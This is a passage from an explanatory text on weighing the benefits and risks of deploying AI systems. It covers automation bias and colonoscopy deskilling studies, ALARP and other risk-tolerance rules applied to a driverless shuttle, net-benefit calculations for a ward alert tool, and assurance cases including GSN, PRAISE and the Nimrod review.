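Automation bias can cause harm even when a tool is as accurate as advertised. In the earlier hypothetical, the ward tool missed 40 of the 100 patients who deteriorated and averted one serious harm per 1,000 patients. Suppose staff would have recognised and treated 20 of those 40 without the tool, but now overlook five of those 20 because their scores are low. If treatment would have prevented serious harm in one in ten of the overlooked patients, the tool causes an average of 0.5 serious harms per 1,000 patients, which cancels half of its benefit. Neither a test on old records nor a shadow trial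 would reveal this, because staff don't see the scores in either.

People may defer to a machine because agreeing with it can feel safer, not just out of laziness. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, points out that a clinician who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

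Staff may also lose skills they no longer practise, which would matter whenever the tool was unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

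The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

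It is much less clear that AI caused the fall. The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that tiredness or lack of time could explain the lower rate. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits.

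The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not adjust for that. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than the 22.4 per cent on days without it but lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Doctors becoming less attentive could explain this, but so could heavier workloads or a different mix of patients lowering detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the effect on cancer is also uncertain.

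In a letter about the study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that deskilling is too simple a description. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts. They consider reallocation unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

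A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. It also tested a different situation, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

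The Polish situation is closer to what a hospital would face in a computer failure, when staff who are used to the tool suddenly have to work without it. There is too little evidence to estimate that risk precisely, but the hospital can use a range and check whether the tool's benefits still outweigh its risks at the worse end. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

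Before the tool arrives, the hospital has to measure how well its nurses recognise deterioration, or such an audit will not be informative. If it waits, it may repeat a problem that Budzyń and colleagues suspect in earlier colonoscopy trials, where doctors who already used AI on some patients also examined the comparison group. In the Polish centres, detection with AI was about three percentage points higher than detection without it in the same period, but about three points lower than detection in the months before AI was introduced.

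## Rules and calculations for weighing benefit against risk

Once the hospital has even rough estimates of benefit and risk, it needs a rule for comparing them. Safety regulators have developed several, mostly for factories, railways and power stations. These rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same system, because some limit the risk to any one person while others compare the system with whatever it replaces.

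### ALARP and the limits of tolerable risk

The main British rule requires organisations to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Employers therefore have to take some precautions whose burden outweighs their benefit.

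The safety magazine SHP notes in *Legislation and proportionality* that this was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 Act now governing workplace safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, still relies on it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

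Most real cases fall somewhere between these, and then a ratio can help. The association of British pipeline operators summarised HSE's view in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). An operator can reject a precaution if:

cost of the precaution ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

The courts have given no authoritative guidance on the size of this factor, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's rules of thumb, which go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Whether the organisation can afford the precaution makes no difference.

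Usually nobody does this arithmetic, because HSE expects employers to follow established good practice and assumes that good practice already strikes the right balance. There may be no established good practice for a new AI system, so its developer is more likely to have to make the comparison from first principles.

ALARP applies between two limits, which HSE set out in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The upper limit is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Above it, HSE would normally rule out an activity whatever its benefits. Below an annual risk of 1 in a million, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and seldom asks for further reductions. The upper limits rarely rule out an activity in practice, since even British construction workers had an annual risk of about 1 in 17,000 in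 the late 1990s. HSE calls the figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense. Industry uses them widely, in ways that Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

### Rules that compare the system with something else

French law takes the existing level of safety as its standard. The rule was long known as GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A 2003 decree applied it to trams, metros and similar systems under the name GAME ("at least equivalent"), and it now covers driverless road transport too. STRMTG, the French agency that oversees these systems, explains the rule in its *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025).

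"Overall" means that a weakness in one part of the system can be acceptable if a gain elsewhere or a stricter operating rule makes up for it. But the operator can't count the lives saved when people take the new service instead of driving. The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record, so the operator can't choose a dangerous one.

If an innovative system has no suitable reference, the operator can derive a target from accident records, using the figures in STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025). The calculation multiplies the rate of fatal accidents per kilometre for ordinary vehicles by 0.2. This reduction reflects a competent and careful driver rather than an average one, and also allows for the European Union's goal of cutting road deaths. In practice, "at least equivalent" therefore means a fatal accident rate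 no higher than one-fifth of the present average.

Positive risk balance requires a system to cause less harm overall than the people it replaces. A German government ethics commission adopted it for automated driving in 2017. The reasoning is that people already cause deaths, some of which a safer machine would prevent. The machine may make mistakes that no person would make, as long as it does less harm in total. GAMAB requires only that the system be at least as safe as the reference, which can be another machine. The result under both rules depends heavily on what the system is compared with. Average human driving includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a machine can be safer than the average and still be less safe than a sober professional.

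The third comparison is with natural mortality. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) summarises minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, as the rule that a technology must not add significantly to the risks people already face. The usual figures come from the European railway standard EN 50126, which puts the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die, at 2 in 10,000 a year. The standard allows one technical system to add up to a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, because people are exposed to many systems at once.

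The starting figure is rather high for a rich country today. HSE gives a 1999 death rate of 115 per million for British girls aged 5 to 14, and a twentieth of that is about 6 in a million. A cap of this kind gets stricter as children get healthier. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes the US nuclear regulator's similar goal of limiting the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans face.

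### One shuttle under every rule

These rules mostly concern healthy people going about their lives, so a driverless shuttle is a better test case than a hospital tool. Suppose a town wants to replace its buses with driverless shuttles that would cover 10 million kilometres a year. The buses have fatal accidents at the average rate for French urban public transport, which STRMTG gives as 2.84 per 100 million kilometres. Engineers estimate that the shuttles would halve that rate to 1.42. If each fatal accident kills one person, deaths would fall from 0.284 a year to 0.142, or from about one every three and a half years to one every seven.

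The risk is spread unevenly. A quarter of it falls on 1,000 people who live along one narrow street, so each of them has an annual risk of 0.142 × 1/4 ÷ 1,000, or about 1 in 28,000.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 1.42 fatal accidents per 100 million km, against 2.84 for human drivers | Pass |
| GAMAB, in its basic form | The same two figures | Pass |
| GAMAB, with the French target | 1.42, against a target of 0.57 | Fail |
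| MEM | 1 in 28,000 a year on the narrow street, against a cap of 1 in 100,000 | Fail |
| HSE limits and ALARP | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Pass if no further precaution is reasonably practicable |

The last verdict depends on what else the town could do. Suppose barriers along the narrow street would cost £100,000 a year and halve the risk there, preventing 0.018 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a round figure for illustration, the barriers would cost 2.8 times their yearly benefit of about £35,500. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject them, and so would ALARP with a factor of 2. With a factor of 10, the town would have to build them. The town would have trouble defending the lower factor, because the street's risk is much closer to the upper limit than to the lower one.

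MEM gives the oddest result, because following it means keeping the buses, which expose people on the street to a risk of 1 in 14,000, twice what the shuttles would impose. MEM makes more sense for a technology that replaces nothing, such as the first delivery drones over a village. Its result also depends on how many people the risk is averaged over. If all 50,000 residents shared the risk equally, each would face a risk of about 1 in 350,000, and the shuttles would pass.

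The French target has a similar drawback, since refusing the shuttles keeps a service that kills twice as many people. The target is easier to defend if the developer could soon do better, because early approval would remove much of the pressure to improve. The choice of comparison matters more than the small differences in wording between the rules. Private vehicles on ordinary French roads have only 0.63 fatal accidents per 100 million kilometres, less than half the shuttles' rate. But a bus carries more people than a car, so a comparison per passenger would be fairer.

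ALARP determines how far the town must reduce the risk, but not whether the town needs shuttles at all. Radiation law has a separate principle for this, called justification. The French nuclear regulator ASN explains that under this principle, an activity may be banned if its benefit does not seem to outweigh the health risk.

### Putting a price on risk

Cost-benefit analysis can address the wider question because it converts everything into money. The £2 million in the barrier calculation is a value of preventing a fatality. In 2001, HSE used about £1 million, the figure that British transport officials used for road safety. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million and could expect one fewer death among them. The figure is a price for small reductions in risk, not the amount anyone would pay to rescue a particular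 person or a court would award for a death.

The main argument for using such a value is consistency. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of these values, partly to stop spending where the costs are not justified. Without a common value, one department might spend £10 million to prevent a death while another refused to spend £100,000 to prevent one. Decision-makers still face the choice even if they don't set an explicit price. If the town refuses the barriers, it has decided that preventing a death on that street isn't worth £5.6 million.

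If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the shuttles' safety benefit over the buses is worth £284,000 a year. If they cost £500,000 a year more to run and bring no other benefit, they fail the analysis, even though they meet the positive risk balance criterion. This result is reasonable if the town could save more lives by spending the money on pedestrian crossings, but not if it would spend the money on a new town hall.

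If the shuttles killed twice as many people as the buses but saved £3 million a year in wages, the analysis would easily approve them, because the extra 0.284 deaths would count as a cost of £568,000. The most serious objection to cost-benefit analysis, which HSE also raises, is that comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Some people also believe that certain hazards are morally unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE's framework therefore sets a fixed upper limit on risk and weighs costs against benefits below it.

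Other objections concern the monetary value placed on preventing a death. How much people will pay to avoid a risk depends on how they would die, and HSE doubled its figure for deaths from cancer. It also depends on how much money they have, so a value based on each group's own willingness to pay would give poorer people less protection, a problem that a single national figure avoids.

The result also depends on the discount rate. HSE describes a rate of 3.5 per cent a year for costs and a lower effective rate of 1.5 per cent for safety benefits, because people value safety more as they grow richer. At 3.5 per cent, a death prevented in 20 years counts for about half as much as one prevented today, and at 1.5 per cent it counts for about three-quarters as much. HSE wants organisations to vary such assumptions and see whether the answer changes. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as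 the sole argument that a risk is ALARP.

### Net benefit on the ward

Annual limits on the risk of death are of little use on a hospital ward, where patients are already ill. The hospital has to weigh real cases found against needless call-outs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to do this in 2006, now widely used for medical prediction tools. It counts true positives minus false positives, with the false positives weighted by how much harm each one does:

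net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients and p the risk at which one would act. Suppose a nurse would call the response team for any patient with more than a 10 per cent chance of deteriorating, and is undecided at exactly 10 per cent. Of ten patients at 10 per cent risk, one will deteriorate and nine will not, so the nurse must consider the good done by reviewing that one patient equal to the harm done by nine needless reviews. Each needless review therefore counts for one-ninth of a real case, which is 0.1/0.9, or p/(1 − p). A nurse who would act at 5 per cent accepts 19 needless reviews for each real case.

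The ward tool raised 60 true and 200 false alerts per 1,000 patients, but only 20 of the true alerts told staff something new. Counting only those 20 gives:

p = 5%: 20/1,000 − 200/1,000 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ +0.0095

p = 10%: 20/1,000 − 200/1,000 × 0.10/0.90 ≈ −0.0022

The first result means the tool is worth as much as finding 9.5 new cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The second means the ward would be better off without it. The result changes sign at a p of about 9 per cent. The software is the same in both lines, which differ only in how many needless call-outs the hospital will accept for each real case.

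Counting all 60 true alerts overstates the tool's benefit, because staff had already recognised 40 of those patients. A vendor would probably count them all anyway. At p = 10 per cent this gives 0.060 − 0.022, or about +0.038, which makes the tool look clearly worthwhile. That figure would be right only for a ward where nobody was watching the patients.

Counting all 200 false alarms may overstate the tool's harm for the same reason. If the tool replaces an older score that would have raised 100 of them anyway, the tool adds only 100, and net benefit at 10 per cent rises to about +0.009. For both true and false alerts, the hospital should count only what the tool changes.

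The formula also omits patients who miss treatment because of a reassuringly low score. In the earlier example of automation bias, staff acted on half of the new alerts and reached 10 extra patients, but overlooked five whom they would otherwise have treated. If they also act on half of the false alarms, then even at p = 5 per cent, the more generous value, the benefit is (10 − 5)/1,000 − 100/1,000 × 0.05/0.95, or about −0.0003.

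Since people disagree about p, a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of p. It usually includes two alternatives: reviewing nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and reviewing everybody. Suppose staff would also fail to recognise 20 of the 40 deteriorating patients whom the tool misses. Reviewing everybody would then find 40 new cases but require 900 needless reviews, for a net benefit of about −0.007 at p = 5 per cent. The tool's net benefit of +0.0095 is higher than that of either alternative.

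A full decision curve also counts the alerts again at each p, because a hospital willing to act at 5 per cent would set a lower alert threshold than one that waits for 10 per cent. The two calculations above use the same alerts, so they show only the effect of the value judgement.

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and reports that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. For a ward tool, the hospital will often have to choose the risk threshold p itself. A nurse with twelve patients may prefer 15 per cent, while a patient who fears being missed may prefer 2 per cent.

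### What a single total hides

All of these calculations add up harms and benefits that may fall on different people. If the shuttles saved ten passengers but killed four more pedestrians, they would save six lives overall and pass the positive risk balance test. The pedestrians would have reason to object, since they took on more risk so that passengers could travel more safely. On the ward, a true alert may help one patient while a false one leaves another waiting, and using p means treating these patients as interchangeable.

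Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue that requires asking who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. The simplest remedy is to report results separately for each group and require that no group be made much worse off. STRMTG partly addresses this by warning that an operator who meets an average target must still deal with any particular place where the system is unusually dangerous. The town could reroute the shuttles away from the narrow street even if the total were acceptable.

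How much risk is acceptable also depends on consent. HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times as high for workers as for the public. Workers are paid and have at least some choice about the job, but an unpaid pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a driverless shuttle. A passenger is somewhere in between, and has less choice once there are no buses.

Public concern can also lead to stricter regulation than the calculated risk would suggest. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. Britain then introduced licensing for adventure activities, though the historic risk of death was low and it normally reserved formal licensing for much more dangerous work. HSE sees this as evidence that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on such trips.

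A very small individual risk can add up. HSE would call a 1 in a million annual risk of death broadly acceptable, but if a system imposes that risk on 60 million people, 60 of them die each year. This matters for software that a company can copy to every hospital or vehicle in a country.

The total is also the same whether people die separately or in a single disaster. For major industrial sites, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths in 5,000 years average one per century, which would attract little attention if the deaths happened one at a time. Shuttles that share software are more exposed to such disasters than buses with separate drivers, because one faulty update could affect the whole fleet at once.

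### Precaution or expected value

The rate of 1.42 fatal accidents per 100 million kilometres is only an estimate. By the rule of three for failure-free trials, the shuttles would have to cover about 106 million kilometres without a fatal accident before the town could be 95 per cent confident that they are no worse than the buses. This fleet would need more than ten years to cover that distance, so the town has to decide without that evidence. If the estimate is right, keeping the buses would lead to an average of 0.142 more deaths a year than switching to the shuttles.

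The precautionary approach is to wait until the developer has shown that the shuttles are safe, and to give severe harm more weight than its estimated likelihood would suggest. HSE accepts a version of this when uncertainty is large. *Affirmative safety* would similarly require developers of advanced AI to show that certain risks are below a limit set by a regulator, with 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons. This approach is attractive because whoever creates the risk has to produce the evidence. Another argument for it is that the lives a new machine was expected to save can't compensate the people it hurts.

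The strongest objection to precaution, associated with the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that waiting also carries risks. If the town must avoid any option that might cause serious harm, it can neither introduce the shuttles nor keep the buses. Precaution seems to be a clear guide only because people tend to overlook the deaths they are used to. HSE adds that planning around worst cases systematically overestimates risk and can lead to disproportionate costs.

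The expected-value answer is to multiply each possible result by its probability and choose the option with the best average. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the shuttles halve the death rate and a 10 per cent chance that an undiscovered fault makes them five times as deadly as the buses:

0.9 × 0.142 + 0.1 × 1.42 ≈ 0.27 deaths a year

This is slightly better than the buses' 0.284, so the town should go ahead. But if the chance of a fault is 15 per cent, the average rises to 0.33 and the town should refuse. The decision changes at about 11 per cent, and nobody can measure the probability of an undiscovered fault accurately enough to tell 10 per cent from 15. The strongest objection to using expected value in safety decisions is that the answer can depend on a number that is close to a guess.

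The town can avoid some of this conflict by starting small. If it runs shuttles on a tenth of its network for a year, the faulty version would cause an average of 0.14 deaths instead of 1.4. Injuries would also reveal the fault sooner than deaths. French urban public transport has about 58 non-fatal injury accidents per 100 million kilometres. If injury accidents are proportional to deaths, the faulty shuttles would cause about 2.9 of them during the trial and the good ones about 0.3. The chance of a year with no injury accidents would be 75 per cent with good shuttles and 6 per cent with faulty ones, so such a year would lower the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

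A trial like this gives both sides much of what they want, and it is usually better than arguing over the initial guess. It works because the town can stop the shuttles and the fault shows up in ordinary driving. The case for precaution is stronger when the hazard is something like a faulty update that disables every shuttle's brakes at once, which would probably not happen during a one-year trial. The town could require the operator to send each update to a few empty vehicles first, even if the chance of such a failure in the expected-value calculation were close to zero.

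## Setting out the justification as a written argument

The hospital now has a benefit claim, a list of hazards, some rough numbers and a rule for weighing them. It can tie these together in writing with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor, and that the offshore oil industry and the railways did so later, after their own disasters.

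### Claims, evidence and the links between them

An assurance case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin pump with no AI. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the writer must first define the terms of that claim. A design document identifies the pump, the treatment guidelines define routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. These definitions form the context of the claim, so the case does not cover a different pump or the same pump in unusual use.

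The writer then chooses a strategy, which explains how the sub-claims together support the claim above them. Hawkins's strategy is to address each hazard in the pump's hazard log: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. Each hazard gets a sub-claim, which the writer divides further until there is evidence for every part. The strategy assumes that the log is complete, because a hazard missing from it could make the top claim false even if all three sub-claims are true.

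Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, references to evidence in circles, and context in boxes with rounded ends. Arrows run down from each goal to whatever supports it, so a reader can start at the top and trace the support for each claim. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

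GSN draws on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s used the term "warrant" for what connects evidence to a claim. Suppose the hospital's evidence is that the ward tool flagged 60 of 100 past cases of deterioration, and its claim is that the tool will flag about 60 per cent of cases next year. The warrant is that next year's patients and records will resemble the old ones. With a learned model, the warrant is often the weakest part of the argument, but it is easy to leave out because it seems obvious.

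### PRAISE: an argument that includes benefit

The insulin pump could pass every step of its safety case and still be useless, because the safety case doesn't have to show that anyone needs the pump. PRAISE, the ethics template by Porter and colleagues, does require a benefit. It is based on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute all of this fairly. Its top claim is that using the system would be ethically acceptable, meaning that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

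The worked example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The team first lists the groups that would benefit. For each benefit, it must establish how likely it is and how much it matters to that group, and plan how to check that people keep receiving it. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

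The team then makes a second table for residual risks and a third for limits on autonomy. The third covers people near the taxis or directly involved in producing them. It records whether the service would pressure or mislead them, whether they can consent, and whether they can stop a taxi that malfunctions. It also records whether the taxi responds to things they care about. A passenger travelling alone at night might not want it to pick up a drunk stag party, for example. A shortened version of the three tables might look like this:

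| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | May be unable to stop the taxi or refuse other passengers |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets and cleaner air, if the evidence supports this | Injury, filming by the taxis' cameras, worse detection of people unlike those in the training data | Cannot opt out of sharing the street |
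| Human taxi drivers | None without compensation | Loss of work | Cannot opt out of sharing the road |
| Developer and operator | Income | Lawsuits, financial loss, damaged reputation | Outside the scope of this table |

The final stage is to argue that the distribution of benefits and risks is fair. The team looks for groups that bear risk but get no benefit, such as the taxi drivers in the table, or too little benefit to justify the risk. If it finds any, it has to change the design, the service or the streets, or offer compensation such as retraining. If it can't fix the problem, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment would be unacceptable. The team also checks whether the service would deepen existing inequalities, for instance because wheelchair users can't get into the taxis.

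Representatives of the affected groups then discuss what is left with specialists from several fields. They repeatedly compare ethical principles, practical constraints and their own judgments about the case, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. Residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse.

The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to almost any plan. Porter and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagines people looking for terms that others with the same aim could not reject. An operator that refused every plan except the most profitable one would not be reasonable in this sense. A driver who objects that retraining is poor compensation for a lost career might be reasonable, but the template has no formula for deciding. Porter and colleagues recommend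 that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep powerful groups from dominating the discussion. That helps, but it also gives that person a lot of influence over what counts as reasonable.

PRAISE is stricter than the positive risk balance test, which considers only total harm, but it is much less precise. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring psychological harm or lost autonomy are not settled, and they present no real case in which the template changed a decision. Its most useful feature is probably that an empty cell can show who bears a risk without benefiting. If the hospital gave patients on heart-slowing drugs their own row, it would list the risk of false reassurance and might have no benefit to enter.

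### From principles down to training data

If the tables list safer streets for pedestrians as a benefit, the team has to connect that benefit to what the taxi's software can do. The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") does this with arguments at three levels. PRAISE is at the top, followed by a safety argument for the whole system, including its operators and backup equipment, and then an argument for each AI model. Each level has to support the claims of the level above.

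One of Habli and colleagues' examples is a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. A missed fire is a hazard, so the system has to identify 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area, locate each to within 200 metres, and report it within three hours of its start. A false alarm is also a hazard because it can draw crews away from a real fire, so the limit is the existing alert service's average of 52 a month. Engineers can trace each requirement for the model back to a way people could get hurt, which they could not do with a general target such as "high accuracy".

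The evidence about the model itself comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method also from York. It has six stages: defining the model's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces its own part of the argument. At the data stage, developers have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the safety requirements. At the verification stage, they might add haze to test images. In one set of image classifiers, different models performed best at different levels of haze, so a single accuracy figure for clear images would have been misleading.

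Habli and colleagues also describe a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its recommendations include doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous, and the first version of the model recommended one in 756 of 2,160 cases, or 35 per cent. Clinicians had made such a change in 60 of the same cases, or 3 per cent. The developers gave the model information about relative changes in dose and added a penalty to the quantity that it minimises in training:

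penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. A change of up to 0.75 carries no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the size of the change. After retraining, the model recommended sudden changes in 170 cases, or 8 per cent.

This is good evidence that the developers reduced a specific hazard, but not that patients would do better, since the test used old cases and nobody received the recommended doses. The rate was also nearly three times the clinicians' even after the reduction. Whether that is acceptable depends on the system around the model, such as whether a doctor has to confirm each large change.

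All of these models have a single task. A hospital might instead build its tool on a general-purpose language model, which the developer did not train for any particular ward. Safety cases for such models mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the BIG template, the developer argues for each capability either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Even if that argument were sound, the hospital could not use it to determine whether the model will leave a drug allergy out of a patient's summary. BIG therefore places the argument about the model under an argument about the service that uses it, which the hospital has to supply.

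The hospital may also have little control over the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an outside supplier can update a model without notice, so the version in the safety case may not be the version in use. The hospital could require the supplier to keep the version fixed until the hospital has repeated its tests, but this would also delay urgent fixes.

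### How an impact assessment differs

An impact assessment is a document that records a system's purpose, expected benefits and possible harms before the system is used. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 explains how to carry one out for an AI system. It recommends describing the intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the data and model, the place of deployment, the people affected, and the measures for dealing with harms. The standard covers effects on individuals, groups and society, so its scope is closer to that of PRAISE than to that of an ordinary safety case.

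An impact assessment helps an organisation find and record the likely effects of a system, while an assurance case has to show that the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. A hospital could properly complete an impact assessment by writing that the tool may miss patients on certain drugs and that staff will monitor this. In an assurance case, it would have to show that the monitoring would catch those patients in time. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation has considerable freedom over how detailed to make its impact assessment.

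An impact assessment is a good first step because it is cheaper than an assurance case and a hospital can start it before it has much evidence. Porter and colleagues treat impact assessments as one source of evidence for an assurance case. An assessment may be enough by itself for a tool that schedules hospital porters, but it is not enough for one that influences who gets emergency care.

### The Nimrod safety case

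The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them look for support and not for faults. Hawkins reports this objection from Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, and largely accepts it. The problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and discount the rest. A team that wanted to deploy the Epic score could truthfully cite its good result from one Yale campus and leave out the much weaker one from another. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. The pressure to overlook faults is worse when the team writes the case at the end of a project, because finding a serious fault then would mean an expensive redesign.

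The best-known failure of such an argument involved an ageing aircraft, not an AI system. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air and exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire-suppression system. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

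The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, is scathing about it. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to be the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports. BAE Systems left the fire hazard, H73, open, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable".

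Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel, dated only from about 1989. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' base could have added what they knew, but Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

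Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, so he wanted to keep safety cases and improve them. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and a new name, "risk cases", to discourage the assumption of safety. Confirmation bias explains only part of what went wrong. H73 was on the list, so somebody had noticed the danger, but the people who signed off the safety case did so without insisting on a proper answer to it.

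### Making the argument look for faults

One remedy is to write doubts into the argument. Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters, and there are two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a group of patients whom the ward tool regularly misses. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not support the claim. For example, if nurses enter readings late, the tool might still work, but a test on old records no longer shows that it does. GSN now has an extension for drawing both kinds, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains.

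According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team should then either refute the defeater (the doubt about the argument) or change the argument or the system to deal with it. The top claim is unsupported until the team has dismissed every doubt or openly accepted it as a residual one. Under this rule, nobody could have signed off the Nimrod safety case while hazard H73 was open. But the rule would not have stopped the ministry's team from closing H73 with a bad rating, so somebody else has to check how the team closes its doubts.

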